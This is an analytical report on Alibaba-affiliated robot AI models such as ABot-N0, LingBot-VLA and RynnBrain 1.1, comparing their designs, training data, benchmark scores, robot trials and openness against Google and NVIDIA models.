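Amap, Alibaba's map and navigation company, entered robot navigation before the Qwen team. Its *ABot-N0* (2026) report, published in February, also describes one model for five tasks. The model shares four of them with RobotNav: reaching a point, following directions, finding an object and following a person. RobotNav's fifth task is driving, while ABot-N0's is going to points of interest, meaning shops and other places marked on a map. That task suits Amap, which already guides people to such places. A delivery robot would need the same skill for the last few metres, where a map's position for a shop may not show which door to use.

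ABot-N0 has an encoder for images and different kinds of goals, a "cognitive brain" that reasons about them, and an "action expert" that produces the movement. Training starts with reasoning, adds movement, and ends with reinforcement learning to align the robot's behaviour with chosen values. Amap named the last stage SAFE-GRPO, after GRPO, the method DAMO used for RynnBrain-CoP. The training routes cover indoor and outdoor settings, including a simulated city.

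The Qwen team's RobotNav report criticises ABot-N0, a competing model, for keeping only a fixed window of recent images, and compares it with RobotNav on several tests.

| Test | Qwen-RobotNav-8B | ABot-N0 |
|---|---|---|
| Following directions, R2R | 72.1% | 66.4% |
| Following directions, RxR | 76.5% | 69.3% |
| Finding unfamiliar kinds of object | 51.2% | 54.0% |
| Following a person: tracking rate | 89.7% | 87.6% |
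| Following a person: success rate | 78.6% | 86.9% |
| Following a person: collision rate (lower is better) | 5.7% | 8.5% |

RobotNav was better at following directions. In the object search, the two models scored three points apart, but ABot-N0 had cameras on all sides and RobotNav had only one, so the gap does not show which model searches better. ABot-N0 also took more direct routes to the objects. Neither model is clearly better at following people.

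By October 2026, Amap had extended the ABot name to other robot tasks, including ones that the Qwen team's and DAMO's models also handle. In the RobotManip report, ABot-M0, a VLA for handling objects, scored 36.0% on the test in which several conditions change at once, compared with RobotManip's 62.6%. *ABot-ER* (2026), from October, is about embodied reasoning, RynnBrain's main purpose, and cites the RynnBrain report.

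### Robbyant's LingBot

Ant Group, Alibaba's financial technology affiliate, has a robotics company called Robbyant. In January 2026, a month before RynnBrain, Robbyant introduced a VLA called LingBot-VLA in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026). It trained the model on about 20,000 hours of real recordings from nine kinds of two-armed robot. That is well over twice the real robot data in RobotManip's training set, although RobotManip's reported total is larger.

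Robbyant tested the model on four kinds of robot, with 100 tasks on each, after further training with 130 demonstrations per task. It reports a clear lead over competing models. The trial was much broader than DAMO's, which had 30 grasps. Adaptation can take a lot of work, since 130 demonstrations for each of 100 tasks is 13,000 for one robot. RobotManip often failed in the test where it had just 130 demonstrations for five tasks.

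Unlike the Qwen team, Robbyant published its base model, code and benchmark data. Its training software processes 261 samples per second on eight graphics cards, which Robbyant says is 1.5 to 2.8 times the speed of other software for training VLAs. Faster training reduces what a small company pays for computing when it adapts the model to its own robot.

Other researchers have used LingBot. *Harness VLA* (2026) describes a system in which a planning agent breaks a task into steps and passes those that involve contact with objects to a VLA whose weights stay fixed. The system uses LingBot as the VLA for two-armed tasks in simulation. DAMO expects robot makers to use RynnBrain in a similar way, as a planner above someone else's action model.

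Robbyant followed with LingBot-VLA 2.0 in July. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) presents the new version as a step towards practical use. During training, the model also learns to predict how the scene will change, guided by a model that processes video and another that estimates depth. It therefore gains some of the benefit of a world model without having to generate video while the robot works.

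*RoboSeed* (2026), an outside evaluation, describes version 2.0 in more detail. The part that produces movements is a mixture of experts with 32 small networks, of which four run at a time, plus one that always runs. According to the paper, the whole system still needs a lot of computation, because the VLM and the processing of camera images run in full. In the evaluation, the model planned 50 movements at a time and the robot carried them all out before the model computed again, so it would be slow to react to a mug that rolled away.

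### One foundation, several efforts

The models from DAMO, the Qwen team and Robbyant have one thing in common, which is that they all build on Qwen.

| Model | Maker | Base | Output | Intended use | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain | DAMO | Qwen3-VL | Mostly words and coordinates | Understanding scenes and planning | Open |
| Qwen-RobotNav | Qwen team | Qwen3-VL | Waypoints | Moving around | No plan to release |
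| Qwen-RobotManip | Qwen team | Qwen3.5-4B | Arm and hand movements | Handling objects | Promised in the report, later ruled out |
| Qwen-RobotWorld | Qwen team | Qwen2.5-VL and a video network | Video | Training data, testing and planning | No link in the report |
| LingBot-VLA | Robbyant | Qwen2.5-VL, then Qwen3-VL-4B | Arm movements | Handling objects | Open |

The bases for LingBot come from the two outside papers, *Harness VLA* for the first version and *RoboSeed* for the second.

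However, using the same base models is weak evidence that the units share a plan. The older Qwen models are free to download, and research groups with no tie to Alibaba also build robot models on them. Robbyant could have chosen Qwen for the same reasons they did. Shared data, joint tests or a division of labour would be stronger evidence of coordination, but there is little sign of these across the units.

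RobotManip's robot recordings and human videos come only from public datasets, as Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-RobotManip* stresses. The Qwen team had less than 10,000 hours of data from real robots, so the 20,000 hours from Ant's Robbyant would have been an obvious addition. The team may not have used them because Ant is an affiliate of Alibaba and not a division. That would not explain why the RobotNav comparison leaves out the navigation model from DAMO, which is part of Alibaba, even though both models were run on the same tests.

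The teams also do much of the same work. By July 2026, DAMO, the Qwen team, Amap and Robbyant had each built a VLA for handling objects, and the first three had each built a navigation model. The Qwen team may have more than one line of robot models, since *One Policy, Many Embodiments* (2026) cites Qwen-VLA, which is separate from RobotManip but also meant to work across tasks, environments and robots.

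The Qwen team's own projects are better coordinated. RobotManip and RobotWorld both learn from videos of people with robot arms drawn in, and the team tested both on RoboTwin-IF. Qwen3.6-Plus generated some of RobotManip's training examples and serves as RobotNav's planner, and the team's image-editing model made RobotNav's simulated scenes look more like photographs. In principle, DAMO's models also complement the Qwen team's, since RynnBrain could plan a task for RobotManip to carry out.

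The evidence therefore suggests several parallel efforts on a common foundation more than a single robotics strategy. This may not be a mistake, because nobody yet knows whether robots will work best with a separate planner, as DAMO assumes, or with a VLA that follows the user's instruction directly, and competing teams let Alibaba try both. Eddie Wu's plan for the cloud business does not depend on which approach works better.

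The overlap creates extra work for companies building robots. In June 2026, a robot maker that wanted open weights from Alibaba's wider group could download a planner, RynnBrain, from DAMO and an action model, LingBot, from Robbyant. It would probably have had to train LingBot to use RynnBrain's plans, because they include coordinates in RynnBrain's own format.

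## RynnBrain 1.1 and the move to Qwen3.5

Alibaba DAMO Academy released RynnBrain 1.1 on 16 July 2026, five months after the first version, and replaced Qwen3-VL with Qwen3.5 as the base. It comes in three sizes, 2B, 9B and 122B-A10B, each built on the Qwen3.5 model of the same size. DAMO published the weights of all three. At two bytes per parameter, the largest takes up about 244 gigabytes and needs a server. The 9B model takes up about 18 gigabytes and fits on one good graphics card.

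DAMO kept most of the February recipe, including the numbered frames, the coordinates written as text and the loss averaging method. It added more data for reading, pointing and planning, and examples of written reasoning in the style of Qwen3.5, which normally reasons before it answers. The two main additions, boxes in real units and a simpler description of a grasp, bring the model's output closer to what a robot arm needs.

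### Boxes in metres

The first RynnBrain gave locations in an image but not their distances. The 2B and 9B versions of RynnBrain 1.1 can also output a 3D box as nine numbers: three for its centre's position relative to the camera, three for its dimensions and three for its orientation. For the mug in the sink, the position might be 0.12 metres to the right of the camera's line of sight, 0.05 metres below it and 0.60 metres in front of the camera.

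The model takes one image and the camera's intrinsics, which include its focal length f, measured in pixels. An object's width in the image is roughly

w = f × W / Z

where W is its real width and Z its distance. A mug 9 centimetres wide that covers 90 pixels is 0.9 metres away if f is 900, but only 0.6 metres away if f is 600. Even with f known, the model has to estimate the mug's real size from experience, because a toy mug half as wide at half the distance would look the same.

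Li and colleagues trained this skill on about a million varied images in which other models had estimated the 3D boxes. People had checked 374,000 of these boxes, and software had selected another 888,000. The team added 1.85 million computer-generated images with exact boxes but only 928 different objects.

On SUN RGB-D, a set of indoor scenes, the 2B model scored 34.3 and the 9B model 41.1, compared with 48.3 for an earlier Gemini Robotics-ER. The scores use AP@15, a lenient measure that counts a box as correct if it overlaps the correct one by at least 15%. For a cube with 10-centimetre sides, a box of the right size can count as correct even when it is 7.4 centimetres off to one side, far enough for a gripper to miss.

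The base models already had this skill. AxionML's *Qwen3.5-2B-NVFP4*, which reproduces Qwen's published scores, lists plain Qwen3.5-2B at 28.7 on SUN RGB-D when it reasons first and 25.6 when it answers directly. Qwen reports 36.2 for the 122B model. If Qwen used the same threshold as DAMO, DAMO's training improved an existing skill, and the 9B RynnBrain outscored a much larger general model. On WildDet3D-Bench, the 9B RynnBrain scored 23.4 and a specialised detector scored 22.6, but RynnBrain had trained on data from the same project as the test.

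### One point instead of four corners

Li and colleagues dropped the first RynnBrain's four-corner grasp rectangle partly because an object can have many good grasps. Unlike a box around an object, a grasp rectangle also has no natural size, because its dimensions depend on the gripper and on the conventions of whoever labelled the data.

Suppose the correct rectangle is 40 units wide and 50 high, and the model's rectangle has the same centre, angle and width but is twice as high. The gripper would go to the same place at the same angle, but the overlap score (IoU) would be only 0.5. Describing a rectangle by its four corners also takes eight numbers when five are enough, so the model can easily output corners that don't form a rectangle.

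RynnBrain 1.1 gives only the centre of the grasp and the angle of the line between the gripper's fingers. The centre of the rectangle used earlier for the mug's handle is (650, 575). The robot's action model has to work out the rest, including depth, direction of approach and how wide to open the gripper.

Much of the source data for the 2.6 million training samples came from simulated 3D grasps, which DAMO turned into images. The software rejected camera positions that hid the object or the grasp. Otherwise, the correct grasp for a mug might be on a handle that the image didn't show, and the model would learn to guess.

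The new format still gives each training example only one target, so the problem of multiple good grasps remains. The format also makes testing harder. DAMO published no score for contact points because there is no standard way to measure whether an unlisted grasp would work. The report instead shows selected examples, including one in which the model adjusts its answer for an overturned mug.

### An action format for different bodies

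DAMO also built a new RynnBrain-VLA, which controls three very different robots. As in February, the VLM itself generates movements by flow matching. Li and colleagues put the movements into a shared list of 81 numbers:

| Part of the body | Entries | Used by Astribot-S1 | Used by Tianji-Wuji |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm joints | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Position and orientation of the hands | 18 | – | – |
| Grippers | 2 | 2 | – |
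| Finger joints | 40 | – | 40 |
| Torso | 4 | 4 | – |
| Head | 3 | 3 | – |
| Total | 81 | 23 | 54 |

The Astribot has two arms with grippers, a movable torso and a head. When it pours wine, the model's output includes seven joint values for each arm, the opening of each gripper, and the positions of the torso and head. These fill 23 entries. A mask switches off the other 58, so they have no effect on the robot or on training. With the squared error that flow matching normally uses, the loss for one moment of movement is proportional to

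Σ m_d (û_d − u_d)²

where u_d is the correct direction from noise to movement for entry d, û_d is the model's prediction, and m_d is 1 for a part the robot has and 0 for any other. If the model predicts 0.9 for a finger joint that the Astribot lacks, m_d is 0 and the mistake costs nothing.

One batch can therefore mix recordings from both robots. Both sets of recordings train the arm entries, but only those from Tianji-Wuji train the finger entries. The same joint angles will put the hand in different places, though, if the robots' arms have different proportions. Qwen-RobotManip, which has a similar list of 80 numbers, reduces this problem by measuring hand movements relative to the camera. DAMO leaves the network to learn the differences.

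The format fits the Unitree G1 humanoid less well. The G1's two three-fingered hands use 14 of the finger entries, but the model controls the rest of the body with a separate code of 64 numbers. SONIC, a whole-body controller, converts the code and the hand values into joint positions. A robot with an unusual controller may need a similar addition.

RynnBrain-VLA plans 32 steps of movement at a time but starts a new plan after every five, while the robot is still moving. Successive plans could conflict, for example by approaching a mug from opposite sides, which would make the arm jerk. Alibaba DAMO Academy uses a method called Real-Time Chunking to steer each new plan towards the old one. The steering is strongest for movements the robot will make before the new plan is ready and fades to zero for later ones, so the robot can still react if the mug rolls away. The model ran on one RTX 4090,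 a consumer graphics card, in a workstation connected to the robot. DAMO lists downloads for the three foundation models but not for RynnBrain-VLA.

### Scores against the first version

| Test | RynnBrain-8B, February | 1.1-2B | 1.1-9B | 1.1-122B-A10B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 70.9 | 72.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| MMSI-Bench | 39.6 | 40.5 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
| MindCube | 56.6 | 61.7 | 86.9 | 89.6 |
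| ERQA | 46.8 | 42.3 | 47.5 | 54.3 |
| RefSpatial-Bench | 59.2 | 58.5 | 67.2 | 79.1 |
| RoboSpatial, pointing | 60.1 | 59.6 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| RoboSpatial, yes-or-no | 80.0 | 60.4 | 68.0 | 70.6 |

The 2B model now roughly matches the old 8B model on most of these tests, which is useful for robots with little computing power. The 9B model improved most on MindCube, by 30 points. It lost 12 points on RoboSpatial's yes-or-no questions, and even the 122B model did not recover that loss. DAMO changed the base model and the training data at the same time, so these scores don't show how much each change contributed.

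Li and colleagues report that the largest model beat every other model in their comparison on VSI-Bench, MMSI-Bench and RefSpatial-Bench. On MMSI-Bench, it led Gemini 3 Pro by 2.8 points, or 28 of the 1,000 questions. People score 97% on that test, according to *MMSI-Bench*, the paper that introduced it.

### Does plain Qwen3.5 get worse with size?

DAMO also compared RynnBrain 1.1 with plain Qwen3.5 at all three sizes. On general questions about scenes and objects, both families improved with size and the gap between them narrowed. On tests that Li and colleagues call reasoning-intensive, RynnBrain's average score rose by 38.6% from the smallest model to the largest, while Qwen3.5's fell by 39.2%. They conclude that the skills tested "require explicit embodied supervision as a prerequisite". They suggest that a larger general model relies more on what it learned from language, which overrides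 the visual input.

The averages match those of just two tests, MMSI-Bench and MindCube. The group's description also includes video reasoning, but on VSI-Bench, the main video test, plain Qwen3.5 improved from 44.1 to 61.0 and then 66.6. With VSI-Bench included, Qwen3.5's average would have been almost flat, at 36.6, 35.8 and 35.5.

Most of the decline comes from MMSI-Bench, where plain Qwen3.5 scored 28.3 at 2B, 13.4 at 9B and 9.2 at 122B. The 9B and 122B scores are suspiciously low, because the questions are multiple choice with four options each, so guessing would score about 25%. Over 1,000 questions, luck would rarely move that by more than three points.

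Stricter scoring could produce such numbers, but the 2B model would then hardly have reached 28.3, which is close to what guessing would score on the standard version of MMSI-Bench. *OpenVLHarness* (2026) distinguishes that version from a "circular" one. Circular tests usually repeat each question with the options in a different order and accept only consistent answers.

Missing answers are a more likely explanation. Qwen states that its models write out their reasoning by default. If DAMO ran the larger models this way with a short output limit, many responses would have reached the limit before giving an answer letter. The 2B model may have avoided this, since its ERQA and RefSpatial-Bench scores in DAMO's report match those Qwen published for direct answers.

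Overlong reasoning does happen on spatial tests. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026) records 591 Qwen3.5 answers whose reasoning exceeded a limit of 32,000 tokens. However, *ArgGYM* (2026), a test of logical argument, found widespread cut-offs only in the two smallest Qwen3.5 models with reasoning switched on. The larger ones normally finish if they are allowed enough tokens, so this explanation depends on a tight limit, and Li and colleagues do not report their limit. The problem would also have to be specific to the newer models, because DAMO's February score of 29.6 for the older Qwen3-VL-8B is close to the 31.1 in *ChainSpace* (2026).

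Other teams' measurements make it fairly clear that something went wrong. *Zooming without Zooming v2* (2026) and *Spatial Harness* (2026) tested plain Qwen3.5 models before trying to improve them. Lou, Chen and colleagues did the same before training Qwen3.5 on spatial questions to make a model called SpatialAxiom.

| Plain model | MMSI-Bench | MindCube | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 28.3 | 37.5 | Li and colleagues |
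| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.4 | 33.1 | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9.2 | 30.8 | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.7 | 47.6 | *Zooming without Zooming v2* |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.7 | 57.6 | SpatialAxiom |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 33.4 | 52.7 | *Spatial Harness* |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 41.9 | 63.5 | SpatialAxiom |

The same 9B model scored almost three times as high on MMSI-Bench in SpatialAxiom's tests as in DAMO's, so model sizes are best compared within one team's results. SpatialAxiom's scores rise from the 9B model to the 35B-A3B model on both tests. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), which tests spatial statements, also found a rise, from 55.8% at 4B to 59.3% at 9B. The 27B model's lower scores came from a different team, so they may reflect a different set-up. There is no good evidence that plain Qwen3.5 gets worse at multi-view reasoning at larger sizes, though none of these teams tested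 the 122B model.

RynnBrain's training still improved the 9B model, by 8.3 points on MMSI-Bench and 29.3 on MindCube when using SpatialAxiom's figures for the base model. DAMO's own figures imply gains of 33.6 and 53.8 points.

The training probably did not have to be about robots. SpatialAxiom-9B started from the same base model, trained on spatial questions about rooms, first-person views and multiple cameras, and scored 51.8 on MMSI-Bench and 92.5 on MindCube. Both scores are higher than the 9B RynnBrain's, and the MMSI-Bench score is almost equal to the 122B version's. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Cai, 2026) reports 43.3 and 85.7 on the same benchmarks for SenseNova-SI, a family trained on eight million spatial examples. RynnBrain 1.1's own training data includes a set called SenseNova-SI-800K. Training on spatial questions could therefore account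 for most of the gain, without the data on grasping or planning.

### Where the base model does better

The largest RynnBrain scored 54.3 on ERQA, the set of questions closest to a robot's decisions. Its base model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, scored 62.0, which is 31 more correct answers out of 400. The smaller RynnBrain models also score below their base models if Qwen's published scores replace the ones in DAMO's report.

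| Test | Size | RynnBrain 1.1 | Base model, DAMO's report | Base model, Qwen's figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERQA | 2B | 42.3 | 33.0 | 43.8 |
| ERQA | 9B | 47.5 | 41.5 | 55.5 |
| ERQA | 122B-A10B | 54.3 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| EmbSpatial | 2B | 73.9 | 67.7 | 77.9 |
| EmbSpatial | 9B | 81.9 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| EmbSpatial | 122B-A10B | 83.7 | 80.5 | 83.9 |
| RefSpatial-Bench | 2B | 58.5 | 30.0 | 32.9 |
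| RefSpatial-Bench | 9B | 67.2 | 37.3 | 58.5 |
| RefSpatial-Bench | 122B-A10B | 79.1 | 69.3 | 69.3 |

The last column gives Qwen's scores with reasoning for the 2B model, and probably for the other two, since reasoning is the default. RynnBrain may have answered directly, since the example code from Alibaba DAMO Academy switches reasoning off and limits output to 256 tokens. Without reasoning, plain Qwen3.5-2B scored 33.0 on ERQA, well below RynnBrain's 42.3. So RynnBrain's training seems to improve direct answers, while a general model that takes time to reason does better on decisions. A planner that chooses a step every few seconds might have time to reason, at least with the smaller models.

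The evidence that the training improves pointing is stronger. RynnBrain beat the base model on RefSpatial-Bench at every size, even by Qwen's own figures. Li and colleagues also report that the smallest RynnBrain locates things better than the largest Qwen3.5. This is true of their average, which includes four of DAMO's own tests, but on RefSpatial-Bench, an outside test, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B scored 69.3 and RynnBrain 1.1-2B scored 58.5. On RoboSpatial's pointing questions the two were level, at 59.8 and 59.6.

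### Robot trials

The strongest evidence that RynnBrain's training improves a Qwen model comes from tests on real robots. Li and colleagues used three tasks, each with several steps. The Astribot had to shake all the petals out of a container and check that it was empty in one task, and pour wine into a glass in another. The Tianji-Wuji system had to pick up spatulas with its many-fingered hands. Each model had 20 trials per task, with the objects in random starting positions, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot completed every step.

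| Model | Petals | Wine | Spatulas | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-VLA, one policy for all tasks | 17 | 19 | 19 | 55 of 60 (92%) |
| RynnBrain-VLA, one policy per task | 17 | 16 | 19 | 52 of 60 (87%) |
| GR00T N1.7 | 15 | 13 | 16 | 44 of 60 (73%) |
| π0.5 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 39 of 60 (65%) |
| Same recipe on plain Qwen | 13 | 13 | 10 | 36 of 60 (60%) |

The comparison with plain Qwen is the most informative. Both versions had the same design, demonstrations, number of training steps and other settings, and both planned 32 moments at a time. The main difference was whether the VLM had gone through RynnBrain's training before it learned to move. If that training had no effect, Fisher's exact test gives about a 0.2% chance of a gap of 16 or more successes in either direction. The February trial, with 23 successes against 18 out of 30, gave only weak evidence of a difference.

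More than half of the gap comes from the spatulas, where RynnBrain-VLA succeeded 19 times and the Qwen version 10. On the two Astribot tasks together, RynnBrain-VLA succeeded 33 times out of 40 and the Qwen version 26, a gap that would occur by chance about 13% of the time. The benefit is therefore clearest for many-fingered hands, which is a little surprising because the contact-point data describes two-fingered grippers.

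The comparison also does not show which part of RynnBrain's training helped. DAMO did not test a version without the 3D boxes or contact points, nor did it build a VLA on the first RynnBrain for these tasks. A Qwen model trained only on spatial questions, such as SpatialAxiom, might have done equally well. Li and colleagues describe the rival's starting point only as "the Qwen base model", without giving its version or size.

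GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 differ from RynnBrain-VLA in design, earlier training and the length of their plans, so those comparisons are between whole systems. RynnBrain-VLA's lead over π0.5 would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, but its lead over GR00T would about 11% of the time. On a further task, in which the Unitree G1 pulled out a chair, RynnBrain-VLA succeeded in 18 of 20 trials (90%) and GR00T in 15 of 20 (75%).

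Training one policy on all the tasks and robots gave three more successes than training a separate policy for each task. Chance would produce a gap of that size more than half the time, so the result doesn't establish Li and colleagues' suggestion that data from one robot improved performance on others. It is still encouraging, because mixing robots could have made the policy worse and apparently did not. A robot maker could then maintain one model instead of several.

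The statistical tests above also don't account for variation between training runs. If DAMO trained each policy once, all 20 trials of a task used the same policy, and a second run might have produced a better or worse one. The objects' positions changed between trials, but the report describes no separate test with unfamiliar objects or tasks, where a better base model might matter most.

DAMO's own researchers trained all the models and ran the trials, and they do not mention using assessors who did not know which model was in control. They gave each outside model the plan length that worked best for it, which was fair. Even so, a team usually knows how to get the best out of its own system, and small training choices could have held the other models back.

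## Alibaba's competition with Google and NVIDIA

Several news organisations presented the February release as a challenge to American companies. A Bloomberg report carried by The Star described Alibaba as taking on Google and NVIDIA. *Alibaba Launches RynnBrain AI Model for Robots* (Jungco, 2026), which drew on reports by CNBC and the South China Morning Post, also named the carmaker Tesla as a rival because it is developing its own humanoid robot. ChinaTalk wrote that people had thought of robot software as "America's game", with Google and NVIDIA as the only major players, and that Alibaba's model showed China making serious progress.

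Bloomberg argued that Chinese companies mostly publish their models while American ones keep their best work proprietary, and that the West could lose its lead if developers around the world can improve an open robot model.

Other commentators thought Alibaba was trying to win over developers. Hwang reports that Adina Yakefu, a researcher at Hugging Face, praised RynnBrain's memory and thought Alibaba also wanted to supply a base layer for robots that other companies would build on. Hugging Face has an interest in such releases because its business depends on people sharing models. Charlie Zheng, chief economist at Samoyed Cloud Technology Group, told the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, that Alibaba's position would depend on the ecosystem it built and on industrial use, as well as on the model's performance. *Alibaba's move this time focuses on embodied intelligence* (Huang,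 2026), a report on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, was more enthusiastic and called the release a significant milestone.

An open model can hurt rivals or bring in customers, and either can happen without the other. Bloomberg's argument therefore depends on how closed Google and NVIDIA are, while the other view depends on whether developers use RynnBrain.

### Which models are open

Unlike Alibaba with RynnBrain, Google has not published the weights of Gemini Robotics-ER, which Li and colleagues call closed-source. Developers use it by sending images and questions to Google's servers, so a robot maker needs a reliable connection and has to share pictures from inside its customers' homes or factories with Google. The robot maker also cannot freely retrain the model on its own recordings, and Google can withdraw a version that its product depends on. A company that has downloaded RynnBrain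 avoids these problems.

In June 2025, Google announced Gemini Robotics On-Device, a VLA small enough to run on a robot's own computer without a network connection. Google offered it only to selected testers, so the company still controls who can use the model.

Like Alibaba, NVIDIA publishes the weights of robot AI models, including its GR00T action models and Cosmos-Reason2, the model that DAMO compared with RynnBrain at launch. Because the GR00T weights are public, DAMO was able to train GR00T N1.5 on its own demonstrations in 2025 and GR00T N1.7 in 2026.

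| | RynnBrain | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | Cosmos-Reason2 | GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public | Not public | Public | Public |
| Terms | Apache 2.0 | Google's terms of service | NVIDIA's open model licence | NVIDIA's own licence |
| Code for further training | Public | Not public | Public | Public |
| Original training data | Partly public | Not public | Not fully public | Partly public |
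| How developers use it | Download | Google's servers | Download | Download |

RynnBrain's Apache 2.0 licence gives Alibaba a small advantage over NVIDIA. NVIDIA's open model licence also lets companies change Cosmos-Reason2 and use it commercially, but NVIDIA wrote the terms itself. Apache 2.0 is a standard licence that most software companies already know, so a robot maker's lawyers may approve it faster.

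RynnBrain is not fully open either. Dang and colleagues do not list its training data as public. DAMO made nine of the data collections itself, including RynnBrain-OCR, which supplied all one million samples used to train the model to read text. Other developers can run RynnBrain and train it further, but they can't repeat the original training to check how much each kind of data contributed.

In Alibaba's launch statement, Liu calls the training software "DAMO's proprietary RynnScale system", but Dang and colleagues describe their training framework as open source. Alibaba DAMO Academy's RynnBrain 1.1 page also directs developers to RynnScale for training and evaluation. Liu probably used "proprietary" to mean only that DAMO had developed the system in-house.

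Bloomberg's division between open Chinese companies and closed American ones is also too simple. The Qwen team has no plan to release Qwen-RobotNav or Qwen-RobotManip, and most of Alibaba's recent Qwen flagships are closed. Google published PaliGemma, the base of Physical Intelligence's π0 models. Google's researchers also published RoboVQA, a set of questions about robot videos that DAMO used in training RynnBrain.

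A company's main source of income explains these choices better than its nationality does. NVIDIA earns money from chips, so it benefits from a free robot model if that leads people to buy its chips. Alibaba hopes free models will bring customers to its cloud. Google also has a cloud business, but it charges for access to Gemini itself, and publishing the weights would let other companies sell the same service.

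### What the companies take from each other

DAMO relied on NVIDIA's technology to train RynnBrain. Each layer of RynnBrain-30B-A3B has 128 experts, and each token goes through eight of them, so a batch of 16,000 tokens gives each expert about 1,000 on average, though some get far more than others. If a GPU handles the experts one after another, much of it can sit idle while it processes experts with few tokens. DAMO wrote code that does all the experts' matrix multiplications in one operation, using templates from CUTLASS, NVIDIA's free library for its own GPUs.

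The model was also too large to train on a single GPU, so DAMO divided the experts between two. To send tokens to whichever GPU held the right expert, DAMO used DeepEP, a library that the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote for NVIDIA hardware. Li and colleagues used the same methods for the 122B version of RynnBrain 1.1. The smaller models are not mixtures of experts and don't need this code.

RynnBrain-VLA ran on an NVIDIA RTX 4090 in the July trials. NVIDIA's researchers also developed SONIC, the controller that turned the model's codes into movements of the Unitree G1. GR00T N1.7, the rival model in the chair-pulling task, also used SONIC to move the robot.

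Some of RynnBrain 1.1's training data came from NVIDIA too. DAMO added NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron data for reading text. The computer-generated images for 3D boxes, about 65% of the images listed for that skill, came from FoundationPose, an NVIDIA research project. NVIDIA had generated them from Google's published 3D scans of household objects. For some of the planning data, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the overall instruction from a list of smaller steps. For example, given "pick up the mug" and "put it on the rack", it might write "put the mug away".

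DAMO could replace some of this more easily than the rest:

- **The graphics card.** RynnBrain's weights are in a standard format, so other chips could run them if they support the model's operations. However, the sample code from Alibaba DAMO Academy assumes CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform.
- **The training code.** A different kind of chip would need its own versions of the CUTLASS and DeepEP parts, which would take specialised engineering.
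- **SONIC.** DAMO would have to train the G1 policy again, because another controller would not understand SONIC's codes.

The other two robots in the July trials do not need SONIC. DAMO wrote its own software to connect the model to all three robots. One loop runs 30 times a second and determines when to request new movements. A second, faster loop runs 200 times a second, fills in the positions between the model's steps and sends commands to the robot. To add another robot, a developer only has to write the part that translates the standard movements for its motors.

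Alibaba's dependence on NVIDIA's chips is a business risk because the United States limits exports of the most advanced ones to China. ChinaTalk discusses these limits in connection with video models, but they also affect anyone in China who trains large robot models. The risk remains even when Alibaba publishes its models' weights, because it needs chips to train the next version and to rent out computing.

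NVIDIA also depends on Alibaba's open models. It built Cosmos-Reason2 on Qwen3-VL, the same model family that DAMO used for RynnBrain. The press was therefore comparing two models that both got most of their abilities from Qwen.

Because RynnBrain-8B and Cosmos-Reason2-8B share Qwen3-VL-8B as a base, it is easier to see the effect of each company's training. In DAMO's February figures, RynnBrain-8B improved on the base model on both MindCube and RefSpatial-Bench, whereas Cosmos-Reason2-8B gained 7.9 points on MindCube but lost 20.3 on RefSpatial-Bench. A loss that large could mean that NVIDIA's training damaged the model's ability to point, or that DAMO did not ask for the points in the format the model had learned.

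The September 2025 partnership between Alibaba and NVIDIA is also consistent with this. NVIDIA loses little if a robot maker runs RynnBrain instead of Cosmos on an NVIDIA card. It would lose more if robot makers stopped using its simulators, controllers and other software, because they could then switch more easily to another company's chips.

### Newer models from NVIDIA and Google

NVIDIA had a new generation of models, Cosmos 3, by the time DAMO published its July report. Li and colleagues compared RynnBrain 1.1 with three versions of Cosmos 3: Edge (2B), Nano (8B) and Super (32B).

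| Test | Cosmos-Reason2-8B | Cosmos 3-Nano | Cosmos 3-Super | RynnBrain 1.1-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 53.7 | 54.9 | 60.9 | 74.9 |
| MMSI-Bench | 31.3 | 36.2 | 41.8 | 47.0 |
| MindCube | 43.8 | 40.5 | 40.2 | 86.9 |
| ERQA | 46.0 | 46.0 | 51.2 | 47.5 |
| EmbSpatial | 77.0 | 81.4 | 83.8 | 81.9 |
| RefSpatial-Bench | 33.1 | 53.1 | 57.0 | 67.2 |
| RoboSpatial, pointing | 24.6 | 33.0 | 24.2 | 69.7 |
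| RoboSpatial, yes-or-no | 76.3 | 77.6 | 74.1 | 68.0 |

NVIDIA's models of about 8 billion parameters improved most clearly in pointing between Cosmos-Reason2 and Cosmos 3. Their score on RefSpatial-Bench rose by 20 points, which would have cut the first RynnBrain-8B's lead from 26.1 points to 6.1. RynnBrain 1.1-9B widened the lead to 14.1 points. On ERQA, Cosmos 3-Nano scored no higher than its predecessor, and RynnBrain 1.1-9B answered only six more questions correctly than Cosmos 3-Nano.

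The smallest models showed the same pattern. On RefSpatial-Bench, Cosmos 3-Edge scored 48.4, about twice Cosmos-Reason2-2B's score, and RynnBrain 1.1-2B scored 58.5. On ERQA, RynnBrain 1.1-2B led Edge by a single question. At the largest size, RynnBrain 1.1-122B-A10B beat Cosmos 3-Super by 54.3 to 51.2 on ERQA and by 79.1 to 57.0 on RefSpatial-Bench, but it needs nearly four times as much memory for its parameters.

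Some of these figures may be unreliable. The 32B Cosmos 3 scored 8.8 points lower than the 8B version on RoboSpatial's pointing questions, but 3.9 points higher on RefSpatial-Bench, which tests a similar skill. DAMO marked only the RoboSpatial scores as its own runs, so the difference may come from how it ran the models. The report also seems to contain a copying error. Cosmos-Reason2-32B and Cosmos-Reason2-8B have identical scores on four of DAMO's own tests (60.0, 37.6, 83.9 and 64.0), and models of such different sizes are very unlikely to match to the decimal on all four.

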